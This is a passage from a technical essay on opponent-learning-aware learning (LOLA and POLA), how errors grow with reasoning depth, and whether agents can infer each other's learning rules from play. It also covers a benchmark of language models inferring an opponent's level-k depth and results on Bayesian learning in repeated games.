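At α = 0.5 the learning rules never settle as levels are added. A naive rider steps by 1 − s, which brings the total to 1 whatever the other rider does. A LOLA rider who expects this concludes that its own pedalling cannot affect the total, so it pushes forwards by 1. A rider of order 2 expects that push and steps by −s, so that the push will bring the total to 1. A rider of order 3 expects the −s, concludes that the other will cancel any change in the total, and pushes forwards by 1. Higher orders keep alternating between these two rules.

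At α = 1 the naive rider overcorrects, and each higher-order rider expects that it must push harder than the rider one order below. Willi and colleagues prove that the step at order n is hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1+s), which grows without limit as n increases. Learning rules that respond correctly to each other exist at this rate, but adding orders does not lead to them.

The boundary is at α = 3/8. The slopes bₙ follow a recursion that doesn't involve the intercepts aₙ. Near its resting value, each further order multiplies a small deviation in the slope by 1 − √(1+8α), which is between −1 and 0 when α is below 3/8. The slopes then converge to the resting value from any nearby start by Ostrowski's theorem, a standard result that Letcher and colleagues use to prove that learning converges. In this game the naive starting rule is close enough. Just above 3/8 the slopes alternate between two values. At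 higher rates they can behave chaotically, because a change of variables turns their recursion into the logistic map, a standard example of chaos.

The shaping part of LOLA narrows the range of α for which the recursion settles. If the riders predicted each other's steps but ignored their own influence on those steps, the recursion would be hⁿ⁺¹ = 2α(1 − s − hⁿ), which settles for any α below 1/2. The bound of Reddi and colleagues gives the same limit for two riders.

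### A wrong base rule in the Tandem game

Suppose the true naive step has a slightly different intercept from the one the agent assumes. Each added level multiplies this error in the intercept by −2α(1+bₙ). At α = 0.1, each level reduces the error to about 0.17 of its previous size and reverses its sign, so about a forty-thousandth remains after six levels. At α = 1, the error doubles in size with each level and is 64 times as large after six.

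Errors in the slope can do more damage. At α = 1, suppose the other rider's true base rule is 2 − 1.9s, but the agent assumes 2 − 2s. An agent of order 3 then calculates a step of 30 − 2s, whereas the true rule would have given about −2.1 − 0.1s. The 5% error in the slope has turned a small step backwards into a large step forwards. At α = 0.1, a 5% error in the slope is only 0.01, and it shrinks to 0.0004 after three orders.

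An agent cannot avoid this problem just by assuming a small look-ahead rate, because that rate is supposed to match how fast the other agent learns. If the other agent learns quickly, a small rate makes the levels settle but also makes the model wrong.

### Where the bounds mislead

At α = 0.5, further levels keep changing the agent's step, but small errors in the base rule disappear. An error in the naive intercept has no effect on order 1, because the naive slope of −1 makes the factor 1+b₀ zero. Small errors in the slope die out within a few orders. Errors can therefore grow when the factor q is above 1, but they don't have to. At this α, the agent needs to know whether the other's order is odd or even, because getting this wrong swaps "step by 1" for "step by −s".

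For LOLA, the bound can also mislead if "distance" means only how far apart two predicted steps are, because a LOLA agent uses the slope of the other's step as well as its size. Suppose that in the Tandem game at α = 0.1 the other's naive step contains a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(100s), which the agent's model leaves out. The model's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope reaches 1. Near s = 1, this can make the agent's own step wrong by 0.2, five times the size of the whole LOLA step at that point. Each further order takes another derivative and is sensitive to still finer detail. An opponent that follows a smooth gradient has no such ripples, but one that switches suddenly between learning rules has steep slopes somewhere.

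When agents best-respond in games with discrete actions, an error can stay the same size as levels are added. A mistake about the starting throw on the rock-paper-scissors ladder, for example, neither fades nor grows. But if an agent is almost indifferent between two actions, a tiny change in its prediction can switch its choice completely, so no finite q applies.

The effect of a given error in the step also varies. If rider 1 misses its best position by an amount e while the other rider's position stays fixed, its loss rises by e², so an error of 0.01 adds 0.0001. But learners take thousands of steps, and a small difference in each can lead them to different outcomes. Reddi and colleagues' bound limits how much an extra level changes a single update, but not how much it can improve the final policy, which may be why extra levels mattered in one of their tests.

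### How far real orders disagree

Willi and colleagues measured how much agents' steps change at higher orders of LOLA in three games. For two agents of the same order, they calculated the gap between each agent's step and the right response to the other's step, then averaged the squared gap over randomly drawn policies to get what they call inconsistency. For agents of order n, the right response is the step of order n+1, so the gap measures how much one more level would change the step.

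The same number also measures how the error from mistaking a naive learner for an opponent that does not learn grows as levels are added. Order 0 is the result of applying Φ once to an opponent that does not learn, so the gap between orders n and n+1 is that error after n+1 levels.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Higher order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 (order 6) |
| Tandem | 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 (order 6) |
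| Tandem | 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 (order 6) |
| Tandem | 1 | 128 | 131,072 (order 6) |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000000004 (order 4) |
| Matching pennies | 5 | 0.005 | 0.15 (order 4) |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 (order 4) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00000009 (order 4) |

The Tandem results agree with the recursion. Inconsistency falls with order at α = 0.1 and 0.3, which are below the boundary of 3/8, and hardly changes at α = 0.5, where the orders alternate. At α = 1, neighbouring orders differ by 2ⁿ⁺² for each rider. The sum of the two riders' squared differences is exactly 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for order 6.

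A learning rate that makes inconsistency grow with order in one game can be harmless in another. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, inconsistency almost vanished at a rate of 0.03, but at a rate of 1 it rose with order and reached 381 at order 4. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. There, inconsistency starts to grow with order at a rate somewhere between 1 and 5.

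The prisoner's dilemma results also count against depth, because higher orders were stable only where shaping was too weak to bring about cooperation. At a step size of 0.03, where the orders nearly agree, every algorithm that Willi and colleagues tried learned mutual defection. At a step size of 1, higher-order LOLA diverged and earned poor payoffs, although Letcher and colleagues found that plain LOLA mostly learns tit-for-tat at that step size. Willi and colleagues report only two step sizes for this game, so higher orders may be stable and still lead to cooperation at step sizes in between.

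### Errors that come back at every level

A wrong base rule enters the calculation once, at the bottom. Wrong payoffs or a wrong learning rate enter again at every level where the agent works out the other's response. If each application of Φ adds a fresh error of at most ε, the total after n levels can reach

ε(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

Even when q is below 1, this limit rises with depth towards ε/(1−q). Adding levels can remove the effect of a mistake about the starting level, but not of a mistake repeated at every level.

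Suppose that in the Tandem game rider 2's true loss is (x+y)² − 3y, because pedalling forwards is worth more to it than rider 1 believes. At α = 0.1, rider 2's naive step then has an intercept of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The table compares rider 1's model, which has the wrong payoffs, with a model that has the right payoffs and whose only error is 0.1 in the bottom step.

| Order of rider 1 | Error in its own step: bottom step wrong | Error in its own step: payoffs wrong |
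|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.017 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.018 |

At order 1, an error about rider 2's learning rule is as harmful as an error about payoffs. At higher orders, the learning-rule error soon becomes negligible, but the payoff error remains because the agent uses the wrong payoffs each time it imagines rider 2's reasoning.

An error in the look-ahead rate, the rate at which the agent assumes the other learns, behaves in much the same way. Foerster and colleagues keep this rate separate from the agent's own step size, so it can be wrong while the step size is right. At the point s = 1, a naive learner would stay put. A LOLA rider with a step size of 0.1 pushes forwards by 0.04 there if it assumes that the other's rate is also 0.1, and by 0.08 if it assumes 0.2. With unlimited depth, the two pushes become about 0.025 and 0.065. The difference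 is still about 0.04, so the extra levels do not reduce the effect of the wrong rate.

Even if the agent knows the other's behaviour, payoffs and nominal learning rate exactly, it can mispredict the next learning step, because a gradient step depends on how the other's policy is parameterised. Suppose rider 2 controls its force y through a number w, with y = 2w. A gradient step on w moves y four times as far as a gradient step on y with the same learning rate, because the slope of the loss is twice as large with respect to w and any change in w changes y by twice as much. An observer who sees only y cannot tell the two cases apart until the rider learns. With a single parameter, this mistake is equivalent to a wrong learning rate, but with many parameters the step can also point in a different direction.

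In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed how much this matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They gave two neural networks of the same design different weights that produced the same policy. After a single LOLA update, the policies were very different. They also tested LOLA on five-number policies, with which it normally learns tit-for-tat, after rewriting the numbers as combinations of one another. This form can express exactly the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs, at any of the payoff settings they tried.

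Proximal LOLA (POLA), proposed as a remedy, measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. Each agent looks for a policy that lowers its loss, with a penalty for moving far from its current behaviour, and assumes that the other agent updates similarly but without shaping. In the ideal version, policies that behave alike also learn alike if each update has a single best solution. The practical versions only approximate this, but agents using them learned tit-for-tat with neural networks and usually still did with the rewritten numbers.

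POLA also worked when agents had to estimate each other's policies from observed moves. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents remembered the whole history, those using estimates cooperated about as well as those with direct access to each other's parameters. In a game of collecting coloured coins, they cooperated slightly less, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates.

This removes an arbitrary choice from the agent's model, but the model can still be wrong. If the other agent takes gradient steps on its own internal weights, its next policy still depends on those weights, and POLA may mispredict it. Two POLA agents learned to cooperate in these experiments even though their models of each other were wrong. As with two LOLA agents, each assumed that the other was not trying to shape its learning, although both were.

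## Can an agent tell from a short interaction how the other learns?

An agent that starts from the wrong learning rule may carry the mistake through every level of its model. It can try to correct the model by watching the other agent, but watching for longer doesn't help if the candidate models predict exactly the same moves. If the predictions differ slightly, the agent needs many rounds to notice, and the other agent may have changed by then.

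### Different depths, same moves

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state when an observer can read a player's depth from its actions. Starting from a known level-0 action, every level up to some maximum K must lead to a different action:

aⱼ ≠ aₖ for any two different levels j and k between 0 and K.

They call this level-K distinguishability. Rock-paper-scissors meets the condition up to level 2 and fails at level 3, where the moves start to repeat. A game with N actions can separate at most N levels, and often fewer, because the ladder may skip some actions. One of Zhang and Sarkar's games has 21 actions, but its ladder includes only 11.

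In some games, even low levels cannot be told apart. Suppose two players divide ten coins. Each names a share, and both get what they asked for if the shares add up to ten or less. A level-0 player asks for six. A level-1 player expects that and asks for the remaining four. A level-2 player expects a demand for four and asks for six, like the level-0 player. All even levels ask for six and all odd levels ask for four, so no number of observations can separate level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar show that the same holds with several kinds of item, whatever the opening demand, as long as both players put some value on every item. An earlier test of strategic depth in language models used a negotiation game of this type.

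Different learning rules can also produce the same play. In the Mod game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 24, and a player scores by choosing the number one above the other's, with 1 counting as one above 24. An order-0 learner that remembers only the last round expects its opponent to repeat its last number, so it plays one higher. A player with a fixed reflex to add one to the opponent's last number does the same. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge point out in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* that these two players behave identically, although only one has beliefs that it updates.

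Veltman and colleagues chose the Mod game partly because its 24 actions make strategies easier to tell apart than the two in matching pennies, which earlier work had used. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (de Weerd, Diepgrond and Verbrugge, 2018) often classified people playing matching pennies as reacting to the previous round without modelling the opponent. In the Mod game, people who knew they faced second- or third-order agents seemed to reason at up to the fourth order, and they scored higher as a result. The larger game may have encouraged deeper reasoning as well as making it easier to detect.

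Players who reason at different depths can also behave identically in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed an experiment in which 394 students each played 25 such games. Before each game, a student picked one of ten strategies, and a computer played it out. A level-1 student assumes that opponents pick among the ten at random. When the reward for joint cooperation was low, the best reply to such opponents was Always Defect. A level-2 student expects a level-1 opponent to choose Always Defect, and the best reply to that is also Always Defect. Watching more rounds would therefore not help an opponent tell the two students apart.

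Gill and Rosokha separated them using the students' stated beliefs. The experimenters had asked the students in the first and last games what they expected others to choose, and paid them for accuracy. One student who chose Always Defect was certain that opponents would do the same, which fits level 2. Another expected half of the opponents to always defect and the other half to play a harsher form of tit-for-tat, which fits neither level.

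Many students' levels stayed unclear even with their stated beliefs. Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error in beliefs and choices, choosing the amount so that as many students as possible fitted exactly one level. In the first game, 14.7% fitted only level 1, 20.1% fitted only level 2, and 34.5% fitted both. In the last game, the figures were 7.6%, 32.7% and 25.6%. An agent in the middle of a game usually has less evidence, because it cannot pay its rival to report its beliefs honestly.

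An experimenter who controls the game can do better. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and that of the next player around the ring. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, used a similar design with four players, which works as follows:

- Player 4 has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Player 3 should respond to that action, player 2 to player 3's response, and player 1 to player 2's.
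- In a second game, a different action is best for player 4. The other three players' payoff tables stay the same.
- A subject in player 3's seat who thinks about player 4's incentives will now choose differently. One who doesn't has no reason to change. In player 2's seat, the subject must think one step further to see a reason to change, and in player 1's seat two steps further.

Each subject plays in every seat, and researchers infer how far the subject reasons from the seats in which they respond correctly in both games. Using this kind of design, Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, meaning they responded sensibly to their own payoffs. Of all subjects, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% reasoned one step further.

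Behaviour can therefore reveal depth of reasoning if someone arranges the right situations. An agent in an ordinary interaction cannot change its opponent's payoffs or move it between player positions. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that even in experiments, the choice of game can distort the inferred order of rationality, and they propose a new class of ring games to reduce the problem.

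### How many rounds it takes

When two hypotheses predict different behaviour, the standard way to compare them is the likelihood ratio. The observer divides each move's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, then multiplies the results.

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies either shows heads 60% of the time or flips a fair coin, and both seem equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% habit by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the habit is real, ten typical rounds contain six heads and four tails, which multiplies the odds by

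1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

It typically takes about 15 such batches, or 150 rounds, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even then, there is about a one in ten chance that, by luck, the evidence favours the fair coin. If the habit is 55% heads, reaching the same odds takes about 600 rounds.

If the habit differs from 50% by a small amount d, reaching 20-to-1 odds takes roughly 1.5/d² rounds, so halving the difference quadruples the rounds. If each extra level of depth shrinks the difference in behaviour to a fraction r of its previous size, it multiplies the rounds by about 1/r². In the table, r is one half.

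| Step up the ladder | Difference in behaviour | Rounds for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 percentage points | 150 |
| Second | 5 | 600 |
| Third | 2.5 | 2,400 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 9,600 |

In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the gap between neighbouring orders shrinks to about a third with each higher order, so an observer who saw the riders' steps through random noise would need about nine times as many steps for each further order. Free computation doesn't reduce these numbers, because the likelihood ratio already uses all the information in the moves about which hypothesis is true. Comparing many hypotheses at once adds relatively few rounds. If the 60% habit starts with a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the 150 rounds become about 380.

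Levels don't always grow more alike. On the rock-paper-scissors ladder they stay distinct up to level 2, so a single throw identifies the level of a player who never deviates, provided the observer knows where the ladder starts. An agent can also act before the odds reach 20 to 1. If the opponent either plays heads 60% of the time or flips a fair coin, the agent loses nothing on average by betting on heads from the start. Waiting matters when the right reply to one hypothesis is a bad reply to the other.

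A learning opponent makes the problem harder because its behavior changes. If it plays 60% heads for only 50 rounds before changing, the odds typically reach just 2.7 to 1. To identify the learning rule, the observer has to measure the change. The observer needs about 600 rounds, 300 before the change and 300 after, to tell whether an opponent moved from 50% to 60% heads or stayed at 55% throughout. Even then, the observer knows only that the policy changed, which many learning rules could have caused.

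Economists have met this difficulty in experiments on how people learn to play games. *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (Salmon, 2001) tested whether four statistical methods could identify the learning rules used to generate artificial data. All four had difficulty, even though the researcher could check their answers against the true rule, which is never possible with human data. Salmon's later paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, reports an experiment designed to gather better evidence. It found signs that people change their decision rule as they play, in which case an observer would have to track a changing rule.

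It is easier to tell how an opponent learns if the opponent is deterministic and the observer can choose moves to test it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) considers an opponent whose next move depends only on how often the observer has played each action in the last m rounds. The observer has a list of candidate rules. In each test, it plays a sequence of m moves to which at least two candidates would respond differently, and the opponent's reply rules out at least one of them. With 20 candidates and a memory of five rounds, about 100 rounds are enough.

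If the opponent's rule includes randomness, one reply may not rule out any candidate, and the observer may have to repeat the same sequence of moves many times. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore propose a method that doesn't need to identify the rule first. It works out a good sequence of moves against each candidate rule, tries these sequences, and shifts towards those that earn more. In the long run it earns at least about half of what an agent that knew the true rule could earn, provided that a neutral move lets the observer reset the opponent's memory between trials.

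### Told the depth or shown the moves

Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) separately on computing a reply and on inferring an opponent's depth. The opponents' depths ranged from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions but had no other information about it.

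The four games all met the distinguishability condition over most or all of this range:

- In a version of the 11–20 game, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly two below the opponent or 8 for being one below.
- A ring version has five players, who earn bonuses for standing in a certain relation to each neighbour's number.
- In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins a prize worth 12.
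- In the Nash demand game, each player asks for part of a prize of 20. If the two demands are too large together, the lower bidder still gets 80% of its own demand and the other gets nothing.

Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as accurate if it was exactly one level above the opponent's. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models for the least noisy histories of past actions.

| Game | Told the depth | Shown 30 actions |
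|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (modified) | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the depth, three of the four models were usually right, even at depths that people rarely reach. Sonnet had the lowest accuracy in every game because it tended to stop one level short beyond level 4, although the steps it did take were correct. So current models can mostly compute the reply in these games. When they were given only the 30 actions, accuracy barely fell in the 11–20 game, apart from a drop for DeepSeek, but it fell sharply in the auction and the demand game.

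The 30 actions were enough to recover the opponent's depth, so a shortage of data does not explain the collapse. In the auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time and a level-6 opponent almost never does, so a few bids are usually enough to tell them apart. The models' inference may be partly responsible. Consistent with this, all four models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning treated the opponent as someone trying to predict them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3% in those trials and 19.3% in the rest, although it reasoned this way in only 6% of trials.

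The scoring probably explains another part. The past actions contained random variation, and the best reply to an opponent that varies is not always the best reply to its most common move. The average earnings of each reply can be calculated from the published payoffs and noise formula. Against the level-5 bidder, the scoring counts a bid of 6 as correct. That bid earns about 3.0, but a bid of 7 earns about 3.9 because it also beats the opponent's occasional 6. Against a level-5 opponent in the demand game, the scoring counts 14 as correct, which earns about 5.5, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.4. A model that responded well to the actions it saw would have scored badly in both games.

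The models' errors fit this explanation. In the auction, 77.5% to 89.5% of answers were within one level of the target. In the demand game, where the better reply is two steps away, at most 6% were. A similar problem affects the deepest opponent in the 11–20 game. Zhang and Sarkar report that the models fell back to 70 instead of choosing 50 in 64 of 80 trials, but 70 earns slightly more against those noisy actions. The test therefore gives good evidence that language models can compute deep replies, but weaker evidence that they can't infer depth.

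An agent can also choose its moves to learn more about its opponent. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on discovering hidden rules by experimenting, including the strategies of opponents in games. The models shared a weakness in planning which experiments to try. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, so the result may not hold for today's best systems.

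### Estimating a learner from its play

In the estimated version of LOLA, an agent tries to shape an opponent whose policy it has to estimate from observation. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Agents that take every coin they can reach average zero points, and both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone.

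Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, which would give them their own colour 50% of the time. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters learned to take their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from each other's moves, they took their own colour about 60% of the time, losing roughly two-thirds of the improvement over indiscriminate collecting.

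The interaction was not short, since the agents played thousands of games in parallel between updates, with their policies fixed. They fitted their estimates to the most recent games because each opponent's policy changed with each update.

Foerster and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so neither agent could recover the other's actual weights from its moves. The estimates were also noisy, which made the predicted learning steps less accurate. The first reason may matter more, because POLA agents, which measure updates by changes in behaviour, lost only a little cooperation when they used estimates in a similar coin game. The two methods also differ in other ways, however.

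These agents estimated only each other's current policies and assumed the learning rule. The drop from 80% to 60% therefore came from estimating policies, which is easier than identifying how the other agent learns.

### Opponents who mislead

The calculations so far assume that the opponent's moves are representative of its behaviour. An opponent that knows someone is watching may choose its moves to mislead the observer. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until the other player agrees to bet money, then plays well.

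They study this kind of deception against learners that look only at how often each action has occurred. One such learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves. Suppose it plays a version of matching pennies in which it wins a point if the pennies match and loses a point if they don't. It can also sit out, which gives it a tiny guaranteed payoff and its opponent nothing. If all its options look equally good, it chooses heads.

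The deceiver simply alternates, starting with tails:

1. The learner has no history, chooses heads and loses.
2. It has now seen one tail, so it chooses tails. The deceiver shows heads and wins again.
3. The learner has seen one head and one tail. Matching seems to earn nothing on average, so it sits out, and the deceiver shows tails.
4. Tails are ahead by two to one, so the learner chooses tails, and the deceiver shows heads and wins.

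From then on the last two steps repeat, and the deceiver wins every second round and never loses. If it had announced a fixed probability of heads and stuck to it, it could at best have broken even. Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference the deception bonus, which in this game grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A richer opponent model would protect this learner, and a modest number of observations is enough to support it. The deceiver's counts look like those of a fair coin, but a fair coin would produce ten strictly alternating throws only about once in 500 tries. A learner that also considered the order of the moves would notice the pattern quickly and could start to win.

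A more careful deceiver is harder to catch. If a level-2 player imitates a level-0 player perfectly for the first 200 rounds, the likelihood ratio between a real level-0 player and the imitator stays at exactly 1 during those rounds. The observer can rely only on its prior expectations and on any payoff the imitator has to give up. This loss can be small compared with the gain. In another of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the deceiver gives up one point in every second round to collect an arbitrarily large prize in the round after.

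Free computation would help deceivers as well as their targets. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best sequence of moves against the learner described above is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all large games. This difficulty gives such learners some protection today, which free computation would remove.

The danger of deception depends on the kind of game. When Ahmadi and colleagues drew payoffs at random, the average deception bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with unrelated payoffs, where it was consistently low. An agent in a zero-sum game therefore has the most to gain from knowing its opponent's depth, but also the most reason to distrust the evidence.

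### Do depths that act alike need telling apart?

Much of this difficulty may be harmless. If a level-0 player and a level-2 player always make the same demand, the best reply to both is the same, and an agent loses nothing by confusing them. Differences that are too small to detect also usually have little effect on the best reply.

The objection holds only if the agent wants to predict play in the situation it has already observed. In the Mod game, the learner that remembers one round and the player that reflexively adds one are indistinguishable under the usual rules. But if the winning number became two above the opponent's, the learner would start adding two, while the other player would keep adding one.

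Jin found a split of this kind among people. In ring games where everyone chose at the same time, 50 of the 179 subjects behaved like level-2 players. Some might have been unable to reason further, while others might have been able to but doubted that the other players would reason far enough to make it worthwhile. Both explanations predict the same choices in those games.

Jin then changed the order of play so that one player moved last, after seeing what the others had done. Subjects no longer had to trust that player to predict anyone, because the player could respond to what the others had done. But subjects still had to take one more reasoning step than before to find their own best choice. Of the 50 subjects, 21 took that step, 21 failed to, and 8 didn't fit either pattern. The 21 who succeeded had also done much better on a separate test of cognitive ability, which supports the idea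 that the two groups really differed. Among the 39 subjects who had behaved like level-3 players, 20 had reached their limit and 15 had not.

An agent that wants to shape how another learns mainly needs to predict how the other will react to new situations. The shaping agent's next update may produce behaviour the other has never seen, and two opponents that have played identically until then can respond to it in opposite ways.

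## Would unlimited observation, or sight of the other's code, be enough?

More observation seems likely to help an agent that cannot tell how its opponent would react to something new. Suppose, then, that the game repeats forever, every player sees every move, and computation stays free.

### Learning to predict the path of play

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players in this position. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using. A strategy is a rule that gives the next move after any history, so a method of learning counts as a strategy. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected long-run payoff. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use, they eventually predict future play accurately. Play then comes to resemble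 an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the other players' actual strategies some probability above zero. A tiny probability is enough. If the true strategy starts with probability w, the agent's total prediction error over all rounds is at most

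ln(1/w)

on average, where the error in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between true and predicted probabilities. For w equal to one in a million, the limit is about 13.8. In a game with two actions, a forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 to the total. The agent can therefore expect to make errors of that size in no more than about 690 rounds, however long the game lasts.

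A deep agent doesn't have to choose a depth in advance. It can give some weight to naive learners, every order of LOLA and many other rules, and adjust those weights as it gathers evidence.

It is hard to find beliefs that work for both players at once, because each player's best reply has to be among the strategies the other considers possible. One set of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The set includes the strategy of never defecting first. After any defection, both players expect permanent defection, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, so the best reply is always in the set. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if tit-for-tat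 is added, the best reply may fall outside the set. For two decades, researchers knew only small examples of sets that work.

### What an endless record leaves out

Even with a grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict only what happens on the path of play. Suppose an agent and its opponent both cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, punishing a single defection forever, or cooperating whatever happens. All three strategies would have produced the same moves, so the agent's odds between them are the same after a billion rounds as before the first. The best replies differ, though. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator gains a point in every round.

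Shaping depends on this missing knowledge. In the toy game from the first section, agent 1 controls x and loses xy, and a naive agent 2 raises y by αx. At x = 1 and α = 0.1, agent 1 sees y rise by 0.1, which also fits an opponent who raises y by 0.1 whatever x is. Both models predict the same next value of y, but the right step for agent 1 is −0.12 against the naive learner and −0.11 against the other, because agent 1 cannot shape the second opponent. If x keeps changing, agent 1 can soon tell the two models apart, but once play has settled, further rounds don't help it do so.

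The agent can get the evidence by experimenting, but the experiment may reduce its payoff. For example, defecting once against an opponent who never forgives shows the agent how that opponent reacts, but it also ends cooperation for good.

An agent's beliefs may also deter it from experimenting. Leike and colleagues construct an example from matching pennies, with players who don't know what game they are in. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever. Player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 one-third, although either could win every round by changing its play. Neither changes, because each started out nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth and they predict their rewards correctly, but they never see evidence that would correct their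 belief about departing from the routine.

Leike and colleagues show that agents using Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again, which forces it to explore. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a near-best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Since a best reply to a learner takes account of how the learner will react, such agents should eventually shape one another about as well as their situation allows.

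However, the guarantee covers only the situation the agents have reached. If an agent defects once to test an unforgiving opponent, defecting permanently is then a best reply, so the agent meets the guarantee even though it has lost the benefits of cooperation. The agents still do not generally learn what others would do after histories that never occur.

### Optimising can defeat prediction

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, if players hold sufficiently diverse beliefs and optimise against them, each chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out, so their beliefs lack a grain of truth.

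Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate Nachbar's point with matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and cares only about the current round. With no initial leaning towards either side, the matching player always picks the side the other has shown more often, and the other player does the reverse. If both choose heads when the counts are tied, they play as follows:

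- The matching player shows 3 heads, then 7 tails, then 11 heads.
- The other player shows 1 head, then 5 tails, then 9 heads, then 13 tails.

Each player expects something like repeated flips of a biased coin, but sees runs that grow by four each time. No amount of data corrects this expectation, because neither player considered such a pattern possible.

The players could add growing runs to their beliefs, but then they would leave each run early, and this new behaviour might again fall outside what the other considers possible. To see why the problem persists, suppose the matching player follows a fixed, non-random rule. If its beliefs are diverse enough, they include an opponent who works out what the rule will play next and shows the other side, so that the rule loses every round. But if the player can learn to predict any opponent it considers possible, it will eventually foresee these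 moves and match them. It would then be abandoning the rule, so the rule was not optimal given its beliefs.

The theorem also covers randomising strategies, provided that the set meets a further condition, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call purity in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. For every randomising strategy, the set must also contain a non-random strategy whose every move the randomising strategy would make with at least some minimum probability. Nachbar (2003) later extended the impossibility result to a large class of games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

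Learning can still succeed, as the prisoner's dilemma example shows for players with narrow, well-matched beliefs. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also argues that Nachbar requires too much. Players need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set, and they can do this in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

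The growing runs also show when depth helps, because an agent that recognised its opponent as a frequency counter could predict every move and win every round. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of gain by dividing the most an agent can earn against an opponent with a given learning rule by what it would earn if it used the same rule itself. This ratio has no upper limit across games for fictitious play, which responds to how often the other player has chosen each action, or for regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more in the past.

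These gains require an opponent that keeps to its rule. Bajaj and colleagues also designed versions of both rules that check for deviations and punish them. Under certain conditions, the other agent then gains nothing by deviating, even if it knows the rule perfectly.

### Rational players who never learn to predict

Foster and Young's own theorem places no restriction on the players' beliefs or on how they learn from observed moves. It relies instead on small uncertainties about payoffs.

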